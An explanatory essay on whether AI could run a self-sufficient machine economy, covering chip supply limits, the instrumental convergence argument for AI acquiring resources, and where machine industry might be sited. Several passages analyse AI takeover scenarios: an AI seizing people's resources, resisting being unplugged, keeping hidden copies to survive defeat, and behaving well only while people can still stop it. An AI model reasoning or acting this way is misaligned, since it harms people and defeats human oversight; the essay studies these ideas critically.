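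It is hard to say where this supply chain ends. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that if chip production depends on a mine in Chile, somebody or something has to do the work there. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. She would like a detailed map of what each of them does, which would show how much of the human economy the AIs would still need.

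### Whether chip production limits growth

Chips are the part of the supply chain most likely to hold a machine economy back. Printing the finest patterns requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is their only commercial maker. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview (*Dylan Patel*) that he expects EUV machines to become the main limit on computing power by 2028 or 2029. ASML can make about 70 a year, and Patel expects that to rise to little more than 100 by 2030, even if its suppliers expand aggressively.

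Making enough of Nvidia's latest chips for one gigawatt of data centres requires passing wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, through a machine about 2 million times. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt of new chips a year therefore occupies about three and a half machines. Patel expects 700 machines to exist by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if AI used all of them.

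That could support a lot of automation. Binder's servers draw about 12 kilowatts each, and the central estimate from the section on robots gives each one the computing power of about 30 human brains. By that estimate, one year's production would match 500 million brains working around the clock, and EUV machines would not delay the first few doublings of a robot economy. If a brain needs 100 times as much computing power, which is plausible, the same chips would match only 5 million. In either case, later doublings would be a problem, because at 100 new EUV machines a year, going from 700 machines to 1,400 would take seven years, while the rest of the economy might be doubling every year.

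Binder answers that chipmaking equipment is a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could afford to build far more of it and start earlier. Patel's prices support this. Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of computing they make possible costs about $50 billion. If a machine takes three years to deliver and the economy doubles every year, the builders must pay for it when the economy is an eighth of its size at delivery. This in effect makes the machines eight times as expensive, at about $10 billion, which is still only a fifth of what the data centres cost.

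Money may not be enough, however. Binder's method assumes that any industry can expand if it gets enough inputs, and Binder concedes that it could miss a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. An EUV machine makes its light by hitting each droplet of tin three times with a laser. About 18 extremely precise mirrors direct the light onto a wafer, which accelerates at nine times the force of gravity and has to stop within nanometres of its target. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at the optics company Carl Zeiss work on these machines, and says that nobody could train more of them quickly. ASML also has thousands of direct and indirect suppliers, many of which have lived through slumps and doubt that demand will grow as much as AI companies predict.

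Sceptical managers and slow training are features of human firms. Once an AI had learned to finish the mirrors, its copies could work in every new plant, and an AI that controlled the whole supply chain would not need to persuade thousands of companies to expand. It would still have to learn the skill, make the equipment and test each mirror. Patel's limit is a reasonable forecast for 2030 with people in charge, but it is weaker evidence about how fast machines could expand production once they ran the industry.

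Chipmakers could also get around the shortage by making older designs with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a longer wavelength of light than EUV machines. ASML already makes hundreds of DUV machines a year, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that plants can print finer features with them by building up a pattern in several steps. Patel's interviewer said that an older Nvidia chip, the A100, does about a third as many calculations per second as a much newer one at the same numerical precision. If so, older plants could make up much of the shortfall.

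Patel replies that this comparison understates the gap, because large AI models run on many chips at once and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. He cites a twentyfold difference between two recent Nvidia generations running the same models. But both generations use the same manufacturing process, so the difference comes from better chip design and networking, some of which engineers could apply to older processes. Patel accepts that the industry might use the older plants if computing became valuable enough, despite the higher cost and power use. A machine economy with plenty of power might well make that choice, though it would still need pure silicon, chemicals and precise optics.

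Time is a further obstacle. An advanced chip plant takes two or three years to build, whereas Amazon has built data centres in eight months. Each wafer then spends months going through thousands of steps, and an early error may not cause a visible fault until hundreds of steps later. Engineers have usually needed a year or two of trial runs to make a new process reliable. A better analyst could find the cause of a fault after fewer runs, but each run would still take months unless the process itself changed. Chip production would therefore probably lag at first, but it might later keep up, because builders could start many plants at once and copy a process that already works.

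### Brains as evidence that chips are unnecessary

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that any component shortage would last, because people or AIs would redesign the product to avoid the scarce part. He also argues that AI needs no rare components, because human brains are powerful computers and biology builds them from sugar, water and oxygen.

The list of ingredients is a simplification, but Byrnes is right that intelligence does not require rare materials. This does not by itself solve the chip shortage, because chips are already made mostly of silicon, which is common and makes up about a fifth of the lunar soil in NASA's table. The scarce resource is the ability to purify silicon and print precise patterns on it.

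Brains are evidence that physics permits a route to intelligence that avoids the whole chip industry, since living cells build them by arranging molecules precisely in warm water. But people know how to produce a brain only by growing one in an animal, and today's AI software could not run on it.

If biological or molecular manufacturing worked, AI could do without most mines and precision tools. Cotra suggests that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She thinks this could happen before robots learn to run the existing supply chain, if very capable AIs in a data centre directed laboratory research by people and robots. Lee thinks the necessary technology might take decades to develop.

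The AIs would need ordinary chips while they did that research. Patel describes cost models that write off an AI chip after five years, though many chips last longer. If AIs lost their human suppliers and could not run the chip plants, they would have perhaps that long to develop a replacement, and they would also have to keep the power on. They would not face this deadline if the existing industry kept running.

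### Forecasts of self-sufficient AI

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. To meet her standard, the AIs would have to repair their power plants and buildings, make new chips and robots, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. They would also have to cope with pollution from their own industry and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. They would need the robots and other equipment already in place when the people disappeared, not just the knowledge of how to do these things.

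Lee gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. In Cotra and Lee, he bases these estimates partly on delivery robots he saw at an American university, which worked well but were still not everywhere six years later. Even after someone builds a robot with a worker's full abilities, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions that are cheap and easy to repair.

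The slow spread of delivery robots is not very strong evidence about chip plants. Lee himself attributes it partly to low profits, whereas chipmakers already struggle to meet demand from AI companies. His argument about repairs is stronger. If a robot's elbow wears out every week, a machine economy needs many spare elbows and something that can fit them. Cotra thinks poor control limits today's robots more than poor bodies do, and the success of simple grippers with better software partly supports her view. Lee says a rapid rise in humanoid production would suggest he is wrong. The rise in 2026 is weak evidence against him, since many of the robots went to shops and theme parks.

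The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the chip industry vanished but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip plants, because thousands of specialists know which settings prevent which faults. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do these jobs because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. Under her own test, though, they would have to learn it before their existing chips failed. Her first reply therefore matters more, because AIs trained to do these jobs would gain the knowledge while the specialists were still there.

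Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to keep the rest. That could be enough for an industrial explosion, so someone could share Lee's doubts about self-sufficient AI and still expect very fast growth. If people did only 1% of the work, the same number of workers could support an economy 100 times as large. That would allow more than six doublings before labour ran short, provided that people could get to where the work was. But if the people disappeared, production would stop without their 1%, just as the lunar factory would stop without chips.

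## The argument that AI would acquire resources

A machine economy that made its own chips and repaired its own robots could expand without people, but that is no reason to think it would. Rivalry between owners might push it to grow, as Binder argues, though a single AI in control of everything would have no rivals. According to the best-known argument for expansion, even this AI would gather all the matter and energy it could get. That would include what people need to live, so many fears of an AI takeover rest on this argument.

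### Five premises

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", one of which is to acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a more careful version, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals, because the same things are useful for nearly all of them. Neither author numbers the premises, but for resources the argument needs five:

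1. An advanced AI acts to achieve some final goal.
2. More matter and energy would help it achieve almost any final goal.
3. However much it has, more would still help.
4. Taking more costs the AI less than it gains.
5. What people use is among the things it would take.

An AI could take resources from people without disliking them. Bostrom's example is an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would produce more digits, and computers need matter and power, which people are already using. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, made a similar guess about an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that Minsky thought it might consume the Earth to build supercomputers to search for a proof.

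Whether an AI has a final goal (premise 1) depends mostly on how people build it. Omohundro thought almost any design would end up with one. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would waste money travelling in circles, so an AI that could improve itself would remove such inconsistencies. This reasoning does not depend on human psychology, but it is weaker than it looks. Bostrom notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them if it never meets a clever bookmaker. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a system could not play chess or direct air traffic without wanting anything. Commercial demand is a better reason to expect goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that AI that carries out plans by itself can replace human workers, so people will choose to build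 it.

The AI would also have to keep its goal long enough to act on it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, forecasters have less reason to expect an AI to pursue one fixed purpose for centuries, but it would still have a use for resources while its goal lasted.

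Premise 2, that matter and energy help with almost any goal, rests on simple means-end reasoning, since building, computing and travelling all use both. There are exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, mentioned in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, and one imagined by Gallow that wants only to destroy itself and can do so at once. Such goals are probably rare, and even an AI with a goal that sounds tiny can benefit from more resources. An AI that just wants to keep a single button pressed, an example from Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, could still use a backup power supply and a wall around the button.

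Premise 3, that more resources always help, is the part of the argument most easily confused with human motives. People keep acquiring things long after meeting their needs, and Bostrom attributes much of this to the pursuit of status, mates and influence. He argues that an AI without these motives would still have reason to acquire more than the computers it needs to run its own mind, because it could use the surplus to think faster, keep backups and strengthen its defences. Even an AI that cared only about one small region of space could use outside resources to plan for that region and guard it. An AI could have these reasons without desiring wealth for its own sake, but only if it keeps looking for small improvements, and people could build many useful systems that don't.

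Bostrom thinks acquiring resources would take little effort (premise 4) because of the technology an AI could develop. Once an AI could build a space probe that copies itself, one successful launch could start the settlement of much of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit might justify the effort. Bostrom concedes that an AI without that technology may find expansion not worth the effort, and that a late starter may find that rivals have taken everything within reach. He also notes that impatience would not by itself end expansion, because an impatient AI gives less weight to future effort as well as to future gains. But the gains come later than the effort. If an AI cares half as much about something for every year it has to wait, a project that yields its gains after ten years must return 1,024 times what the AI put into it.

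Premise 5 says that the AI would take things that people use. Some writers object that the universe has plenty for everyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI with a use for more resources has a reason to take those here as well as those elsewhere, unless the ones here aren't worth the trouble. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries around 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. By these figures, burning everything alive on a piece of land would yield about as much energy as ten days of its sunlight. The more lasting source of energy would be the sunlit land, which people need for crops.

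### The projection objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both objected that fears of this kind attribute human motives to machines. They argue that the wish to dominate is a product of evolution, because our ancestors competed for rank and mates, and those who gained rank left more descendants. An AI has no such ancestors, so intelligence alone would not make it want to rule anyone. Even among people, the most intelligent are often not the most power-hungry.

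The objection can be extended beyond dominance, because an agent with one consuming purpose that never has enough is also a familiar human type, like the miser or the obsessive collector. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) makes such a comparison when it describes a carelessly designed chess robot that would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". If listeners believe in the robot because they have heard of sociopaths, the argument gets some of its force from a resemblance that isn't evidence for it.

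The usual reply is that the argument doesn't assume an urge to acquire resources. Omohundro defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that willpower must hold back. He compares acquiring resources to filling in a tax return, which most people do to save themselves trouble, without any urge to do it. An AI could likewise seek a power station because it would be useful, without any urge to have one.

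This reply succeeds against the objection as Pinker and LeCun make it, because none of the five premises mentions rank or rivalry. An evolved wish for rank might even be the safer motive, since an AI that only wanted to be ahead could stop once it was ahead. An AI that wanted digits of pi would have no such stopping point. But the reply only defends the step from goals to resources. It gives no reason to think that an AI's goal would be open-ended, or that the AI would care about nothing else. (An AI that learned its goals from people might also have picked up their ambition, in which case evolution would have supplied the motive after all.)

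### What the formal models prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to turn the argument into theorems. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the AI chooses an action in every region, and some actions are possible only with the right resources. The AI assigns a value to each region's final state and adds up the values. They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and yields extra. They give the example of solar panels, which generate more energy than it takes to make them.

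The main theorem covers a region whose condition does not matter to the AI. If a "cheap lunch" there would let the AI do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, every best plan takes something from the region. Another theorem extends this to regions the AI cares about, as long as the AI would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose in those regions.

A toy universe made of digits illustrates the theorems. Suppose people live in a region that reads 101 and want it to stay that way. The AI wants only to have as many 1s as possible in another region, which reads 000. Destroying a digit releases one unit of energy, and changing a digit uses one. The best plan is to destroy all three of the people's digits and use the energy to turn 000 into 111. If the AI also wanted 1s in the people's region, it still would not leave 101 alone, because it could destroy the 0 for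 energy or turn it into another 1.

The model shows that an AI's indifference would not protect people, but it assumes much of what the argument has to establish. Extra resources never harm the AI, and a cheap lunch by definition yields resources worth at least as much as those it uses, which is premise 4. The AI also always finds the best plan, and the model treats other agents only as part of an environment the AI can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could plan so well. They also find that their AI would trade with people as long as trade brought in more than force, but they think this would hold only while the AI was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

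In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result about options rather than resources. Thorstad (2024) describes their model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. An AI moves between a limited number of states, each with its own reward. The power of a state is roughly the best reward the AI could get from there, averaged over all the rewards the states might have had. Suppose the AI can either shut down for good or carry on and settle in any one of three other states. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number, and carrying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a patient AI would prefer to carry on in three cases out of four.

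By the general theorem, if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. The theorem applies to shutdown because shutdown leaves only one future. Turner and colleagues conjecture that AI systems would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad shows how much the result depends on how states are counted. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of 30 harmless states where the AI counts sheep and from which it can never return. If there are still three other states, the AI's favourite ending is harmless in 30 cases out of 33. This would be an unreliable safeguard, because an AI that cared about the outside world would regard all 30 states as much the same. But the original three-to-one result is then open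 to doubt as well, because it came from the modeller's decision to describe shutdown as one state and carrying on as three.

### Costs and scruples

Gallow grants that an AI might desire anything and asks what it would then do. A billionaire's wealth would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow doesn't pursue it because trying would take time and would likely fail. On this view, Bostrom's thesis rests on too quick a step from what would be useful to have to what is worth pursuing.

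Gallow also charges the argument itself with projection. Some people say that a superintelligence would have to give up little to acquire resources. But this assumes something about its desires, because how much it gives up depends on what it wants. An AI that loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt the calculation to seize a power station.

This seems partly right. A solar panel takes the same number of days to generate the energy used to make it, whatever its owner wants, and an agent that needs energy for its goal has to take that time into account. But how much an interruption matters to an agent depends on its desires, and so does any dislike of fighting or digging. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an AI's desires, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Not knowing an AI's likes and dislikes therefore makes it harder to predict, but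 doesn't clearly make it less inclined to acquire resources.

For a single choice between two actions, Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more actions, the AI is somewhat more likely to choose one with a predictable result. If an action has one certain outcome, the AI may strongly like or dislike it. If an action could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, their values partly cancel. The action's value then varies only half as much from one set of desires to another, so it is less often the best or worst option. This effect does not favour collecting steel, and it can be small. In Gallow's illustration, the AI chooses among three actions, with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

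But considering only a single choice leaves out the main reason to collect steel, which is to build something with it later. When Gallow considers several choices in a row, there is a bias towards actions that leave more choices open. Gallow distinguishes this from a bias towards resources or power, and concludes that it gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. That conclusion is fair, since destroying humanity would also close off some choices. The distinction matters less for forecasts of construction, because an AI that can make steel usually has more choices later than one that can't.

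Thorstad objects that agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Anyone who argues that an AI's pursuit of resources would lead to catastrophe has to show that the AI would care so little about anything else that it would sacrifice humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't show this. In their toy universe, the modeller chooses how much the AI values the region where people live, and Thorstad observes that designers could set that value high.

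A high number is less reassuring than it seems, because an AI that greatly valued the people's region would fill it with 1s even if the people preferred another pattern. Still, Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that designers will fail. Showing that they will fail requires evidence about how designers train AI and how well the training works, which a theorem about unknown goals cannot provide.

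Tarsney defends part of the original thesis against both critics. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one position extends that range in every direction compared with another, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. More money, energy or computing might extend the range in this way, though Tarsney admits that treating them as useful for every end takes quite a bit of idealization.

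Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and ranking positions by power can then fail to predict which one an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, which leaves a sixth for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, and wants only to avoid one outcome, prefers the first position because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that is hard to please, and wants only one outcome, prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict both agents' choices.

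Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an AI with that much power could achieve nearly any goal. It is much less informative about AIs in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out quieter options. Tarsney also points out that one agent can have power without another having less. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily give way, each has complete control over the toppings. This isn't true of agents that want different things and won't give way, which might well be the case if people needed land for farming and an AI needed the same land for solar panels.

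### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI with an easily satisfied goal would be harmless in some cases, but in others it might keep acquiring resources. Gallow describes an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this AI because it would delay the milk. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips, and argues that it might never stop. Its goal isn't urgent, so after making the paperclips it could keep testing them and gathering resources for more tests, since each test would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded.

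Bostrom's example works only if gathering extra resources has no downside that matters to the AI. Even a tiny downside would eventually end the testing. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1%, and each round of gathering and testing cuts it by 90% but carries a one-in-a-million risk that people notice and undo everything. The first four rounds are worthwhile, but the fifth would reduce the chance of a mistake by only 0.9 in a million, less than the risk it adds, so the AI would stop.

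The same reasoning applies to a single large seizure. Suppose an AI either achieves its goal or fails, and has a 99% chance of success with modest resources. Seizing much more would raise the chance to 99.9%, but people might stop the attempt, and then the AI would lose everything and certainly fail. If the risk that they stop it is r, seizing pays only when

(1 − r) × 0.999 > 0.99

so r has to be below 0.009 divided by 0.999, or about 0.9%. The table gives the limit for other starting points.

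| Chance of success with modest resources | Chance after a successful seizure | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09% |

Where people can still resist, these numbers support the sceptics' case. An AI that faced a 2% risk of defeat would do better to leave other people's property alone, even if it had no scruples. But an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and could make a million times as many after seizing that property, would try even if it were 99.99% sure to lose. Whether the benefit of more resources runs out (premise 3) can therefore matter more than how intelligent the AI is. Means-end reasoning cannot settle whether it does, because that depends on the AI's goal.

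If an AI were so much stronger than people that its risk of defeat was only 0.1%, it would seize everything to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.8%, and people would lose as much as they would to the paperclip maker. Thorstad suggests limiting how much any outcome can be worth to an AI, or making it averse to risk. Neither would help in this case, because no outcome is worth more to the AI than plain success, and seizing everything is the less risky choice.

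The assumption that a defeated AI loses everything is also somewhat human-centred. A person who leads a failed coup may not survive it, but software can leave copies of itself elsewhere, and Bostrom notes that an AI may care little whether any particular copy survives. If hidden copies would still have a 90% chance of achieving the goal after a defeat, the highest risk worth taking rises from 0.9% to about 9%. An AI in no hurry could also wait for the risk to fall, so its good behaviour while people could still stop it would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

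People can also change the numbers. If cooperating with them gave the AI a 99.8% chance of success instead of 99%, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 0.1%. Another idea, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, is to build an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough. An AI that accepts a 99% chance would not need to seize resources. But a plan to seize them would also be good enough, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that the same is true of a plan to build a second, more powerful AI that does try to maximize the result.

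### What counts as a resource

Forecasters tend to assume that "resources" means things people value, such as land, money and metals. This is an extra assumption that the argument does not support. Omohundro's list is more abstract and consists of "space, time, free energy and matter", where free energy means energy that can do work. As Bostrom says, which kinds of matter are useful depends on the technology available. For example, people once used uranium mainly to colour glass and pottery.

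Tarsney lists money alongside energy and computing as an all-purpose resource, and it may be the most useful of these to an AI that buys chips and hires people. But money is useful only while someone accepts it. A machine economy that traded with nobody would have no use for it, so a forecast in which AI accumulates wealth assumes that a human economy, or something like it, is still running.

Metal and land prices are poor guides for a similar reason. Gold is expensive largely because it is rare and people want it for jewellery and savings, while Binder's minimal power system and NASA's lunar factory both rely mainly on common materials. Land prices depend on jobs, schools and views, so a city plot can cost thousands of times as much as a desert plot that gets more sunlight.

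*Instrumental convergence* suggests a safer way to reason, using a thought experiment similar to the earlier one about an alien machine. Pipes in an alien structure would imply that the builders moved materials from place to place. Pipes work best if they keep their shape, so the builders would have wanted a hard material, such as metal. The need for hardness follows from the pipes' purpose, but metal is just the hard material that people know best. A forecaster who predicts a scramble for metal is also assuming that an AI would choose metal over other hard materials.

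Bostrom is right that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources", but their value as raw material gives an AI very little reason to take them. All human bodies together contain roughly 30,000 tonnes of iron, about the weight of steel the world produces in ten minutes. A machine economy might compete with people much harder for something they seldom count as wealth, such as a place to get rid of waste heat.

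## Where machines would choose to build

People settle where they can breathe the air, find water and keep warm, and where other people already live. Factories follow them because factories need workers. A forecaster who puts AI-run industry on the edges of today's cities, and treats deserts and ice caps as empty because nobody lives there, may be assuming that this pattern will continue. An industry without workers would still need sites with power, cooling, raw materials, slow corrosion and short supply lines, but these sites often differ from the best places for people to live.

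### Seven sites compared

The sunlight figures in this table are rough averages over day and night, in watts per square metre.

| Site | Power | Cooling | Materials and supplies | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate plain | Sunlight of about 130, existing power lines | Air and rivers | Existing mines, roads and factories | Rain and oxygen |
| Desert | Sunlight of 200 or more | Hot air, little water | Local minerals, roads | Dust, but little rust |
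| Ice cap | No sunlight for months | Very cold air | Rock under kilometres of ice, ships in summer | Moving ice |
| Seabed | No sunlight | Near-freezing water | Lumps of metal ore, ships overhead | Salt and pressure |
| Earth orbit | Sunlight of up to 1,360 | Radiators only | Nothing local, rockets | Cosmic rays and debris |
| Moon | Sunlight of about 680, two-week nights | Radiators only | Silicon, oxygen and common metals, three days by rocket | Cosmic rays and sharp dust |
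| Asteroid belt | Constant sunlight of about 190 | Radiators only | Metals, some water and carbon, a year or more by rocket | Cosmic rays |

Cold air is less useful to machines than one might expect. Google and Meta use only 7 to 10% of their data centres' electricity for cooling, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). Building on an ice cap could save at most that much, and would require reactors or very long cables to supply power in winter. Deserts look more underrated. People avoid them mainly for lack of water, but robots don't need drinking water, and steel rusts slowly in dry air. Chip plants and chemical works would still need water, which pipelines could bring.

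One piece of evidence favours building on the seabed. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with more than 800 servers off the Orkney Islands, and when it raised the container two years later, the servers had failed at an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. The company suspected that the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping into things had helped. But a sealed building in a desert could have both advantages without being exposed to salt water.

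Distance matters more to a fast-growing economy than to a slow one. If the economy doubles every year, a two-year journey to the asteroid belt in effect makes a machine four times as expensive. Distance also delays messages. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and between half an hour and an hour to travel to the asteroid belt and back. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person would experience the lunar delay as more than four minutes and the asteroid delay as two to four days. Fast machines that had to work together could therefore have an even stronger reason to cluster than people do.

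### Data centres in orbit

Computing is the first heavy industry that companies have seriously proposed to move into space. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its AI chips on satellites, and in early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data centre satellites. A Chinese group has already run one of Alibaba's AI models on satellites. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

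Orbit is attractive because solar power is more plentiful there. A panel in the right orbit is almost never in the Earth's shadow and produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Engineers have long thought about beaming this power down. Philip Johnston, whose company Starcloud wants to build data centres in orbit, explains in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that most of the energy would be lost on the way, and that much of the power from new plants on Earth goes to data centres anyway. It therefore seemed simpler to put the computers in orbit and transmit their results to Earth. This would not work for a steelworks, because the steel would have to be physically carried down.

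Forethought estimates what one gigawatt of computing would cost over five years.

| Data centre | Launch cost per kilogram | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, on the grid | – | 37.6 |
| Earth, own solar power and gas | – | 36.8 |
| Earth, own solar power and batteries | – | 42.5 |
| Orbit, conservative case | $250 | 48.2 |
| Orbit, middle case | $100 | 35.0 |
| Orbit, optimistic case | $50 | 30.3 |

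Computer hardware costs $25.6 billion in every row, so the choice of site affects only the other costs. The comparison depends on launch costs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, 1,095 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, each carrying about 150 tonnes, put 4 gigawatts into orbit, or roughly 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt. At today's price of about $1,500 per kilogram, launching one gigawatt would cost over $60 billion, more than the computers themselves. At $100 per kilogram it would cost about $4 billion, but SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about ten times, and it had not reused the upper stage at the time of the estimate.

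Cooling is a smaller problem than many people expect. In a vacuum, heat leaves only as infrared light, and the amount rises with the fourth power of the radiator's absolute temperature. A flat panel at 40 °C radiating from both sides gives off nearly 1,000 watts per square metre, so removing a gigawatt of heat would take about a square kilometre of panels. The International Space Station's radiators are much heavier for the heat they remove, partly because they run at about −40 °C in a cooling system designed for a crew. Forethought estimates that lighter, warmer radiators would make up less than 5% of the total cost, though nobody has flown them at this scale.

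Repair is a bigger problem, because about 9% of the chips in a large data centre fail each year and there would be no technician in orbit to replace them. A data centre there would lose about 38% of its computing power in five years. One reader, replying to the forum version of *Will we really put data centers in space*, thinks the estimate is still too favourable to orbit, because chips might fail faster there and the budget for satellite hardware looks low. But the assumption that nobody would replace the chips is also human-centred. Forethought deliberately leaves transformative AI out of its forecast, and an economy with capable repair robots could station some in orbit.

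Human rules also explain part of the interest in building in space. On Earth, a new data centre can wait five years for a grid connection, and by mid-2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the United States. An AI that could ignore planning law would have less reason to build in space. Rules restrict launches as well. Current approvals allow Starship 145 flights a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of orbital computing. Forethought expects little of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030 but finds it credible that much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. The satellites would still depend on chip plants on the ground.

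### How much heat the Earth can take

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, heat from human energy use would rival heat from the Sun within two hundred years. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) calculate how much waste heat would warm an Earth-like planet.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, or 121 petawatts (PW) in total. A petawatt is a million gigawatts. To stay at a steady temperature, the planet must radiate as much as it receives, and because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, a small amount of warming gets rid of a lot of extra heat. If machines release additional heat of P petawatts, the average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin (15 °C), rises by

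ΔT = 288 × [(1 + P/121)^(1/4) − 1]

If machines on Earth used 6 PW of power from nuclear reactors or any other source except sunlight, they would add heat equal to about 5% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The planet's temperature scales with the fourth root of the heat it radiates, and the fourth root of 1.05 is about 1.012, so the planet would warm by about 1.2% of 288 kelvin, or roughly 3.5 °C.

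World energy use is now about 0.02 PW. The last column of the next table shows how long energy use would take to reach each level if it doubled every year.

| Heat released | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Years of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 PW | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | 0 |
| 1.2 PW | 1% | 0.7 °C | 6 |
| 6 PW | 5% | 3.5 °C | 8 |
| 10.4 PW | 9% | 6 °C | 9 |
| 88 PW | 72% | 42 °C | 12 |

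Balbi and Lingam use the last two levels as thresholds. Rapid warming of 6 °C might make ecosystems collapse around the world, and warming of 42 °C could cause the planet to start losing its water to space. They conclude that a civilization whose energy use grows by 1% a year would make its planet uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years. At the growth rates in Binder's forecasts, this would take about a decade.

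The formula leaves out feedbacks that would probably increase the warming, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on the heat that industrial regions might release in 2100, they got 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. But the oceans would delay the full effect by decades, so an economy growing this fast could go far past a threshold before anyone felt the result.

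Solar power warms the planet less than nuclear power does, because most of the sunlight's energy would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels add heat only to the extent that they reflect less light than whatever they cover. Over sand that reflects 30% of the light, a perfectly black, perfectly efficient panel would add heat equal to about 30% of the power it produces. Real panels add more. If a panel on the same sand reflects 10% of the light and turns a fifth into electricity, the planet gains about one joule of heat for each joule of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear plant. At the 40 watts per square metre they produce at a sunny site, Binder's plastic panels would need all the land on Earth to supply 6 PW. People would run out of farmland long before the warming became their main worry.

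### The case for leaving Earth

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that if machines outgrow the planet, they might leave it to us. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he says AIs will realize that most resources are in space rather than in "our thin film of biosphere", since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a 2016 talk in which he predicted trillions of self-copying robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050.

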